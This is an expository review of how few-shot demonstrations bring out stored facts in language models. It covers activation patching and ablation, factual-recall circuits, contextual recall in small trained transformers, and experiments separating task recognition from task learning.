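# How demonstrations in a prompt bring out stored knowledge in language models, and why the mechanism is poorly understood

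## Few-shot prompting and the question it raises

In few-shot prompting, the user gives a language model a prompt containing a few solved examples of a task, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Researchers call the solved examples demonstrations and the new case the query. A prompt without demonstrations is zero-shot. Demonstrations often improve a model's performance, even though they don't change its weights, the numbers set during training. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call this in-context learning and note that whatever the model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends. Researchers disagree about whether "learning" is the right word.

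A short prompt shows the puzzle:

> Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,

The right continuation is "Greece". The prompt comes from *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026), where it introduces a study of small models trained on artificial data. A model can learn several facts about each landmark from ordinary text, such as its country, year of construction and architectural style. The prompt does not state that the country is wanted, and it does not contain the word "Greece". The model therefore has to infer the relation from the examples and recall the fact from its weights. Its training text may also never have presented these facts as bare pairs. Tests of real pretrained models use landmark-and-country pairs too, along with pairs of countries and their capitals or currencies, for instance in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and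 Token Subspaces* (2025).

A prompt can label a complaint about cold soup "bar", an evening with old friends "foo", and so on for a dozen lines. When the last line is "I would not go back to that place", the model answers "bar". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) opens with this case because no training text could have taught the model that "bar" means a bad meal. Wei and colleagues (2023) had already replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar" in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, so that a model could succeed only by using the pairing in the prompt. The change reduced accuracy only a little in large models but a good deal in small ones.

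The foo/bar prompt still relies on stored knowledge, because the model learned to tell complaints from compliments in training. The prompt supplies only the names of the two classes. In the Parthenon prompt, however, the answer itself is stored in the weights, and the examples only indicate which of many stored facts to produce. An explanation of one prompt may therefore not apply to the other.

The behaviour drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that it answered 64.3% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The gain is modest, perhaps because a quiz question already makes clear what it asks for. Brown and colleagues said it was unclear whether the model learns new tasks "from scratch" when it reads the prompt or recognises tasks it learned in training,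 and noted that they meant their terminology to be neutral on the point. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, favoured recognition.

### What happens inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a landmark's name may take several. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To produce text, a program picks a probable token, appends it and runs the model again. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across billions of tokens of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Pretraining stores facts in the weights because storing who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, for example, improves the model's predictions on sentences that mention the book's author.

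Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and replied that the small dog crossed the road. Instruction tuning, which trains the model further on large collections of instructions with suitable responses, largely fixes this problem. A user can ask an instruction-tuned model which country the Parthenon is in, but with a base model it is more natural to write a list of solved examples, since the model is likely to continue the list in the same pattern. Much of the research on mechanisms uses base models, including the three that Gao and Gao examined.

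Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically between 12 and 96 of them or more. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* presents the computation as a stream. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer ℓ, for the last token of the prompt, as

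$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, *a* with the index *j* is the output of the *j*-th attention head in the layer, and *m* is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron). Because these parts are added together, an experimenter can remove or replace one and leave the others in that layer alone, though the change will affect later layers.

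Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current position *i* with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*, and takes a weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

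The number *d*ₖ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A final matrix projects the result to the dimension of the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and values determine what information it takes from them. In this literature, "query" can mean either the unsolved case at the end of a prompt or the vector inside a head, so "attention query" is a clearer name for the vector.

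An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (in the textbook version, setting negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often measure an effect as a change in the gap between the scores of two candidate answers. Gao and Gao use the difference in log-probability between the right label and the wrong one, measured in nats. A gap of 2 nats means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

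Two features of this design constrain any explanation of the Parthenon prompt. First, attention runs only backwards, so whatever the model computes about the task while processing "Colosseum, Italy" cannot depend on the query, "Parthenon". Second, the prediction comes from the position of the last token, a comma. The residual stream there starts with only the comma's identity and position. Attention heads have to bring in everything else, because they are the only components that read from other positions.

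### Three ways to intervene

Activations are the vectors a model computes on a particular prompt. Finding a representation of "country" among them does not by itself show that the model uses it to produce "Greece", so most of the evidence comes from experiments that change an activation and observe the answer.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the output of one component, such as the MLP in one layer, with that component's saved output from the Louvre run. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information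 about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for each component of interest.

Patching reveals different things depending on how the two prompts differ. If the other prompt is an Italian version of the sentence, patching finds the components that register the language. If one prompt has "in the city of" and the other has "in the country of", it finds the components that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model recalls. The few-shot problem is similar to this second case, except that no word in the few-shot prompt names the attribute. To test it, one could take activations from "Eiffel Tower, 1889. Empire State Building, 1931. Parthenon," and put them into the country prompt. If the model's answer shifted from "Greece" towards a date, that would mean the copied activations carried the relation.

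The direction of copying also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". If the second prompt consists of random words, copying the neuron's output from the good run into the random one restores "Prize", but copying the head's output does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". In the opposite direction, copying either output from the random run into the good one prevents the completion. The first experiment tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. A component can pass one test and fail the other, as the head does here by being necessary but not sufficient.

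Ablation removes a component's contribution. The experimenter overwrites its output with zeros or, better, with its average over many prompts, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. In the toy circuit, ablating either the head or the neuron would stop the model from producing "Prize". But some real models contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so a small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that the component was doing nothing. A large drop can also mislead, because removing any twenty heads may damage the model. Gao and Gao therefore compare each set of heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers.

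The third method adds a vector to the residual stream. For the Parthenon, one would run the model on many landmark-and-country prompts, average an activation at the last token, and add that average while the model processes the bare prompt "Parthenon,". If the model then outputs "Greece", the vector has replaced the examples. Todd and colleagues ran similar experiments on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using vectors built from the outputs of a few attention heads. Without demonstrations, adding the vector raised average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, from 5.5% to 57.5%. The researchers counted only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 57.5% is roughly the share of its few-shot ability that the vector recovers. This shows that such a vector can make the model perform the task, but not that the model uses the same mechanism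 when it processes the examples. A vector of arbitrary strength may also push the model into states that it never reaches on its own. To guard against this, Gao and Gao add directions at the strength that the model itself uses and compare them with random directions of equal length.

### The question in three parts

These tools let researchers study the problem in three parts. The first is how the examples identify the task. Researchers can ask what in "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy." singles out the country from everything else the model has stored about the two landmarks, and how the evidence from separate examples adds up. The second is how the result reaches the query, which means finding which heads carry it to the final comma and in what form. The third is the readout, the step that combines a signal for "country" with the Parthenon to produce "Greece". Copying a country from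 the examples would produce "Canada" or "Italy" instead. In the foo/bar prompt, copying is enough for this step because the right label is already in the prompt and the model only has to choose between two.

Progress on the three has been uneven. The function vectors of Todd and colleagues mainly concern how the task reaches the query. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure the model already has, not performing the task itself, so the procedure remains unexplained. Gao and Gao wrote in November 2026 that earlier work had found many of the parts without showing how they fit together: what the model stores at the label tokens, which heads read it, what turns the reading on and off, and how the result gets to the logits. Their account explains this for sentence labelling with two classes and up to twelve demonstrations, mainly in models of three to four billion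 parameters, whereas the largest language models have trillions. It does not cover instructions or long-form tasks. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to fit into a single framework. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes the link between demonstrations and internal mechanisms as still under study.

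A complete answer would have to predict a model's behavior on prompts that weren't used to develop the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment, so a circuit that fits fifty landmark prompts may not fit another in a different format. For the Parthenon, the theory should predict how many examples the model needs before "Greece" becomes its most likely output, and the effect of including a false pair such as "Colosseum, Canada" among the true ones. It should also identify the components whose removal would stop the model from following the relation in the examples but leave its knowledge of Greece intact. The hardest cases to predict may be those where a model gives the right country in reply to a plain question but misses it after a list of examples.

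## Recalling a stored fact when the examples must supply the relation

The model's completion of "The Parthenon is in the country of" is easier to explain than its completion of the list of landmarks, because the prompt names the relation. Studies of such prompts usually treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, in this case the Parthenon, "is in the country of" and Greece. The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute.

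### When the prompt names the relation

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Their main method, attention knockout, stops the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore takes in the relation before it takes in the subject.

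From this and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the subject. They add many of its attributes to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract one attribute from the enriched subject.

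To examine the enrichment, the researchers converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores, as if it had come from the final layer, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". After setting aside common words, they found that close to half of the 50 tokens in the upper layers also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the output of early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while zeroing that of attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

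The evidence for extraction is that, for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. That token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation, so the heads were doing more than passing on the subject's strongest association. Extraction also depended on the enrichment, falling by up to half when Geva and colleagues fed the heads a subject representation from an early layer. In 30% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, they found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the attribute, which suggests that attention layers store some facts as well.

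These figures are imprecise. Reading a middle layer through the final matrix only approximates what the layer encodes, and information can bypass a knockout by moving between positions in earlier layers. About a third of the GPT-2 prompts showed no extraction by attention.

### Several partial answers that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b. One of their prompts was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The map from the residual stream to the logits is nearly linear, so they could multiply a single attention head's output by the final matrix to measure how much the head raised each candidate answer's logit. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, they could also split its effect into contributions from the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens.

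Some attention heads, called subject heads, attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, such as Italy and Rome. They do this even when those attributes are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball". Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise many countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last position also raise many countries. Italy scores highest because components that respond to the subject and components that respond to the relation both raise it, although some individual components would rank another token higher.

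Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by six. One circuit adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by three, and the answer is yes if the total exceeds 1.5, which requires both points. They suggest that models tend to use such sums because several shallow circuits are easier to build than one deep one.

In both the additive and three-step accounts, heads extract attributes from an enriched subject, but the accounts differ in how much the relation guides this extraction. In the three-step account, the last position uses the relation to extract a particular attribute, whereas in the additive account, subject heads extract attributes whether or not they fit the relation. Mixed heads come closest to the selective extraction that Geva and colleagues describe, so one model could well use both methods. The evidence for the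 additive account comes from a small handwritten set of facts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. They also found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) support the general picture and extend it to newer models. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on four instruction-tuned models with one to eight billion parameters. The probes had to identify the relation just before the model names the second entity. With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, probes on the separate outputs of the attention heads were right 90 to 91% of the time, compared with 75 to 87% for probes on the combined attention state. Accuracy fell to about 65% when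 the probes could use only what the heads had taken from the first entity's last token. Most of the usable signal about the relation must therefore come from elsewhere in the prompt, as expected under the three-step account.

The probes did much better on some relations than on others. When they had sixteen relations to choose from, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the largest model was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Relations with a wide range of possible objects tended to be harder. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to expect examples to identify certain relations more easily than others.

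Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer can store facts in its token embeddings, the vectors it starts from, rather than in its MLP weights, which are commonly viewed as a lookup table. Each subject's embedding holds all of that subject's attributes, and a small MLP selects the one that matches the relation. For *N* subjects and *R* relations, the embedding needs a dimension of only about *R* log *N*. Models trained on random facts behaved consistently with this result. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, they learned every fact at dimension 128, compared with 512 when the embeddings stayed frozen at random values.

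In their most telling experiment, they froze a trained model's MLP, invented a new set of facts and computed subject embeddings to encode them. The frozen MLP answered many of the new questions without further training, so it had learned to select attributes in general, not just to reproduce the ones it was trained on. In five pretrained models, they found only correlational evidence. Linear probes could read attributes from the subject's representation, usually best at 50 to 80% of the way through the layers and less well from the initial embedding. This suggests that a pretrained model may gradually build up the subject's attributes by its middle layers and then select from them.

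When Ravfogel and colleagues made the embedding too small to hold the facts, 78 to 84% of the errors gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation. Asked for the Parthenon's country, for example, a model making this error would give its architectural style rather than another landmark's country. Those errors came from a lack of space, but a few-shot prompt that signals the relation too weakly might produce the same kind.

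### Taking the relation words away

In all of these accounts, something at the last position has to indicate the relation, but the few-shot prompt has no words like "country of" from which attention could retrieve it. In "The Parthenon is in the country of", the model processes the subject before it sees the relation, so the relation can't affect the enrichment. In the list of landmarks, by contrast, the examples come before "Parthenon" and could in principle affect which attributes the model adds.

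Vasudeva and colleagues call this case contextual recall. The artificial world in which they studied it has 256 subjects, and each subject has one attribute of each of eight types. One can think of the types as country, year of construction and so on. A statement of a fact consists of a subject, 80 filler tokens that the authors call grammar, and an attribute:

$$X_j^\ell = [s_j,\; g_1, \dots, g_{80},\; a_j^\ell]$$

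*s* is subject number *j*, and *a* is its attribute of type ℓ. The filler stands in for the words that express a relation. A Markov chain generates it, so each filler token is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the previous token. Each attribute type has its own transition probabilities, so the type shows up only in which tokens tend to follow which. A pretraining sequence contains five statements about a single subject, like a short encyclopedia entry. Each statement has a 20% chance of being replaced by meaningless filler.

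The model was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. During training, it first learned to give an attribute of the right type, and later the exact attribute. After 20,000 steps it completed statements in the pretraining format well, but its accuracy was close to zero on prompts like the Parthenon list, which paired different subjects with attributes of the same type and had no filler between subject and attribute.

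Fine-tuning changed this. The researchers trained the model for another 2,000 steps on lists of pairs drawn from 128 of the 256 subjects. Afterwards it also answered correctly when the query was one of the other 128. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use example pairs to retrieve facts already in its weights. It can't have taught the model the answers, because the facts about those other subjects appeared only in the pretraining text.

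A second version of the fine-tuning kept only one to five tokens of filler between subject and attribute, too few to identify the type reliably, so the model had to rely on the attributes in the earlier examples. It then also succeeded on bare pairs with held-out subjects, although it had never seen that format in training. It needed about as many fine-tuning subjects as the model trained on bare pairs did.

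The near-zero score before fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the test requires the model both to infer the attribute type and to handle an unfamiliar layout. In the pretraining text, a subject is always followed by 80 tokens of filler, never directly by an attribute. A model that had learned this format would predict filler after the query even if it had inferred the relation. The short-filler experiment shows that training on the exact test format is unnecessary, but its varied filler lengths also taught the model that an attribute can come early. Fine-tuning on short statements that share no relation would better separate the two requirements.

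### How the small model infers the attribute type

To see what fine-tuning had added, Vasudeva and colleagues compared the output of the second layer's attention at the query's position across different lists of pairs. With no examples, these vectors didn't group by attribute type. With more examples, the vectors for prompts about the same type became more similar and those for different types moved apart, until both the grouping and the accuracy levelled off. The first layer showed no such grouping.

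The researchers then averaged the vectors for each type to get a single vector representing it, known as a task vector. Replacing one type's task vector with another's, or with a mixture of the two, moved the model's answer towards the new type. When the filler for different types had been more distinct during pretraining, their task vectors were further apart, and a smaller amount of the new one was enough to change the answer.

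For a mathematical account they simplified the problem further. A single relation token replaced the statistical pattern in the filler, and the model had one layer of attention and no MLP. They showed by construction that two heads can then recall a fact. Write *h*(*u*) for the vector that represents attribute *u*, with a separate coordinate for each attribute. If the relation is "country" and the subject is the Parthenon, the output is

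$$f = \underbrace{\sum_{u \,\in\, \text{countries}} h(u)}_{\text{relation head}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{u \,\notin\, \text{Parthenon's attributes}} h(u)}_{\text{subject head}}$$

The relation head attends to the relation token and raises every country. The subject head attends to the Parthenon and lowers every attribute that doesn't belong to it. Only Greece comes out ahead:

| Candidate | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
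|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Doric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1889 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

This is a small-scale version of the additive scheme in Pythia. Lowering all the wrong attributes has the same effect on the ranking as raising the Parthenon's own attributes, the way subject heads do in Pythia.

Handling example pairs takes only a small change. The subject head keeps its stored facts and learns to attend to the latest subject, which is the query. The relation head attends to the attributes in the examples, "Canada" and "Italy", instead of the missing relation token. Its weights now link each country to all countries, so it again raises the score of every country, and adding the two heads' outputs works as before. Many subjects share an attribute value, so fine-tuning must cover the values but not every subject, which is why half of the subjects were enough.

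Under certain assumptions, the researchers proved that gradient descent reaches essentially this solution from the pretrained one within a step or two per weight matrix. The first step does not change where the relation head attends, because the prompt contains no relation token. The head first learns which attributes belong together, and training then increases its attention to them. Trained one-layer models developed heads that closely matched the construction, though a different random starting point could produce a subject head that raises the right attributes without changing the others.

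Each answer in this construction has only one attribute type ("Canada" is always a country), so the answers alone reveal the type, and the relation head doesn't need the landmarks next to them. Real facts are often more ambiguous. People's birthplaces and workplaces, for example, are both cities. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case. In its example, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. The prompt "Jack, Boston. Alice, New York." demonstrates birthplaces, and swapping the cities demonstrates workplaces. Both prompts contain the same names and cities, so only the pairing distinguishes them.

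Their model has one attention head and an MLP that they built as a memory of facts. Given any two parts of a triple, the memory returns the third, so a person and a city yield the relation between them. Attention adds up the tokens of the examples, with weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ on the first person and city and *v*₃ and *v*₄ on the second, and passes the sum to the memory. The score of the right relation then exceeds the score of the swapped one by an amount proportional to

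$$(v_1 - v_3)(v_2 - v_4)$$

If all four weights are equal, the gap is zero, because the sum is the same whichever city goes with which person. Training solved this by giving both tokens of one pair more weight than both tokens of the other. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. However, the training data stated the relation as an intermediate step before the answer, and Huang and colleagues proved that without that step their model could not exceed an accuracy of one third.

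Real models may not be able to look up a relation from a pair so easily. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to complete "B is A", and Chughtai and colleagues suggest, on evidence they call indirect, that this happens because attention heads look facts up in only one direction. If stored facts are hard to look up in unusual directions, a model could know that Jack was born in Boston and still fail to recognise "Jack, Boston" as a person and his birthplace.

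### Having a fact and having a route to it

These experiments support a distinction between storage and access. A model has stored a fact if its weights link the subject to the attribute in a way that at least some prompts can bring out. It has access to the fact from a given kind of prompt if that kind of prompt brings it out. After pretraining, the model of Vasudeva and colleagues had stored the attributes of all 256 subjects and could recall them from filler text but not from example pairs. Fine-tuning it on half of the subjects let it recall attributes from example pairs for the other half as well.

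Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) reported a similar result earlier. They trained models on synthetic biographies and found that the models could not answer questions about the people in them. After fine-tuning on questions about some of the people, the models could answer questions about the others. Those questions still named the relation, such as a person's city of birth, so the models had less to infer than in contextual recall.

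The way a model stores a fact affects how easily a new kind of prompt can retrieve it. Vasudeva and colleagues pretrained one attention-only model on 256 subjects and another on 2,048, then fine-tuned both on 32 subjects. Both models recalled facts perfectly and answered perfectly on example lists about the subjects used in fine-tuning. On held-out subjects, the model pretrained on 2,048 subjects did worse, often giving another subject's attributes. Its heads had also matched the two-head construction less closely after pretraining. Two models can therefore score perfectly on plain recall and still differ when the prompt changes.

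So when a real model gives a wrong answer after a list of examples, it may not know which country the Parthenon is in, or it may have failed to work out that the list was about countries. Asking the model directly for the country helps to tell these apart.

### What ordinary text contains

There is good reason to doubt that the failure after pretraining carries over to models trained on ordinary text. Each pretraining sequence in the artificial data describes one subject, so the model never sees the same kind of attribute given for two subjects together. Web pages often group facts this way. A table of countries and capitals is nearly a few-shot prompt, and a travel article may give the location of one monument after another. Fine-tuning on example pairs may have supplied something that ordinary pretraining text already contains.

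GPT-J, a base model, could also name capital cities after ten example pairs in the function-vector experiments. Ordinary pretraining can therefore be enough for contextual recall, at least for familiar relations. The experiments of Vasudeva and colleagues show that a model can learn facts well from text that doesn't teach it to retrieve them from examples. They used small transformers and artificial sequences, so they don't contradict the GPT-J result.

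Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, used real web pages to test the role of training text. They looked for parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar pattern. They trained a model for one small step on earlier phrases and checked whether it then predicted the end of a later phrase better. Some pairs were plain repetitions, while others required knowledge, such as mentions of basketball players followed by their positions. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, so many pairs did not come from tidy lists.

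They then continued pretraining four sizes of GPT-2 on text in which they had replaced the last token of the later phrases with a random one. Few-shot accuracy dropped by 51% relative to models that continued on clean text. Corrupting the same number of tokens at random places reduced accuracy by about 2%. When they left repeated word pairs intact, the drop was still 38%, so exact repetition accounted for only part of the effect.

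To check whether the models had lost the underlying skills, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned each one on 128 examples of each task. They found almost no difference. The largest model reached 62.4% after the loss of parallel structures and 62.1% after random corruption. Losing parallel structures had therefore mainly damaged the models' ability to pick up a task from examples. This resembles the distinction between storage and access, here in models trained on natural text.

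The match is incomplete, because none of their nine tasks required facts about the world. The models changed verb tenses, converted adjectives to nouns, copied words and solved other small language or symbol problems. The random tokens may also have done more than remove helpful text, since they taught the models that patterns in a passage tend to break. A closer test would train a model from scratch on text that states facts about many landmarks but never gives the same attribute for two landmarks side by side, and then compare its answers to plain questions with its answers when prompted with lists of examples.

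## Recognising a known task versus learning a new one

When Chen and colleagues disrupted the parallel structures in GPT-2's training text, the models could still learn each task through fine-tuning, but they became worse at picking tasks up from examples in the prompt. A model might pick up a task by using the examples to identify which of its existing abilities to apply, which researchers call task recognition, or by learning an input-output mapping it did not have before, which they call task learning. Much of the early debate about few-shot prompting was over which of these takes place.

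### Examples as a pointer to a stored task

Reynolds and McDonell made the case for recognition using French-to-English translation. Their argument has four steps:

1. GPT-3 translates better with more examples in the prompt, and a common interpretation is that it learns from them as it reads.
2. A few pairs of sentences contain far too little French to teach the language, so the model must rely on vocabulary and grammar already in its weights.
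3. The examples therefore help mainly by showing that the task is translation and how to lay out the answer. Reynolds and McDonell call this task location.
4. If that is right, a prompt that indicates the task in another way should work about as well without any examples.

They tested the last step on a version of GPT-3 that they believed had 13 billion parameters. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human reference, from 0 to 100.

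| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the GPT-3 paper, reproduced | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain colon prompt | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Sentence introducing a "masterful" translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

The colon prompt was just "French:" followed by the sentence, with "English:" on the next line. With no examples, it performed better than the original format did with ten. Adding one example made it worse, apparently because the model treated the example as an earlier part of the same story, and with ten examples it only returned to its performance without any.

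This is good evidence that GPT-3 could already translate French and that the original zero-shot prompt failed to bring the ability out. It is weaker evidence about examples in general, because Reynolds and McDonell lacked the time and money to try more than one task. Translation also suits their argument unusually well, since a few sentence pairs cannot teach a model French. In other tasks, a few lines can easily convey something new, such as that complaints are called "bar". OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell could not run a prompt that long. Perhaps a longer list does more than identify the task, for example by showing the style of the reference translations.

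### Random labels

A more direct test keeps the examples but removes the information they give about which label goes with which input. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) paired each example input with a label drawn at random from the task's label set, so a glowing film review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". A model that learned the task from these pairings should do very badly.

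"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. It used each model with two methods and counted each pairing as a separate model, for 12 in total. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt, although the two largest models ran on only six of the datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, most of the benefit of having examples usually remained, but GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification.

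Min and colleagues then varied the other ingredients of the prompt:

- **Input text.** Random sentences from an unrelated corpus in place of the example inputs lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- **Label space.** Random English words in place of the labels cost direct models 5 to 16 points. Channel models lost at most 2, probably because they never have to produce a label.
- **Format.** A list of inputs without labels, or of labels without inputs, was about as bad as no examples at all, or worse.

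Format mattered most for MetaICL, a GPT-2 model with extra training on few-shot prompts. When predicting labels from inputs, it kept 95% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification even when the prompt paired random sentences with random labels from the right set. The examples mainly showed the model the possible answers and where to put them.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means capturing how inputs correspond to labels. They acknowledged that adapting to the inputs, labels and format could count as learning in a broader sense.

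The result depends heavily on the labels being informative words. A prompt full of film reviews marked "positive" and "negative" reveals the task even if the labels are assigned to the reviews at random. In Huang and colleagues' birthplace example, only the pairing identifies the relation, so random labels would leave a model no way to tell which relation was wanted.

### Why correct labels matter more than that

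Averages over many datasets can hide large effects on some of them. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and fitted a line to the results,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

where *y* is accuracy and *s* is the percentage of examples with the correct label. The slope came out as high as 0.309, so each additional 1% of wrong labels cost about 0.3 points, and making them all wrong would cost about 31. Individual datasets ranged from a slightly negative slope to 0.815 for one on hate speech, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. The tasks with the flattest slopes tended to be ones that the models could hardly do even with correct examples. They had little accuracy to lose, so their insensitivity does not show that they had recognised the task.

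Accuracy is also a blunt measure, because a model can become much less certain of an answer without changing it. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the probability that models assign to the right label. They used the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families and every number of examples that fitted in the prompt. Wherever a model beat guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always made its probabilities worse. They suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

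- Min and colleagues did not look at probabilities.
- They stopped at 16 examples, and the damage grows with more.
- Only one of their models had over 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly.
- On some tasks the models may have been close to chance anyway.

Kossen and colleagues also tested models on a task that none could have met in training. They took private messages between two of the authors and asked models who wrote each one. Every model except one small instruction-tuned Falcon did better than chance, and accuracy rose with more examples. A model may already know that people differ in style, but it could learn only from the prompt how these two people write. The relevant cues may have been simple, such as a favourite phrase, but the experiment still refutes the strong claim that models never learn a new mapping from examples.

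### Separating the two abilities

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the two ideas into definitions that experiments can test. Suppose that a prompt contains *K* examples, each an input *x* with its label *y*, followed by a query *q*. Write *X* for the collection of example inputs and *Y* for the collection of labels, with no record of which belongs to which. If a model relies only on task recognition, the probability it gives to an answer *a* satisfies

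$$P\big(a \mid q, (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)\big) = P(a \mid q, X, Y)$$

If a model gives the same output whether it sees the demonstrations as input-label pairs or as separate collections of inputs and labels, the pairing makes no difference. Task learning is the ability to learn a new mapping from the pairs, so it requires the pairing.

To measure recognition, Pan and colleagues used random labels, as Min and colleagues had. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all wording that described the task. Because even a digit can have associations (models tended to link "0" with negative reviews), they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for each prompt. They ran both tests, along with an ordinary one using correct labels, on 16 datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

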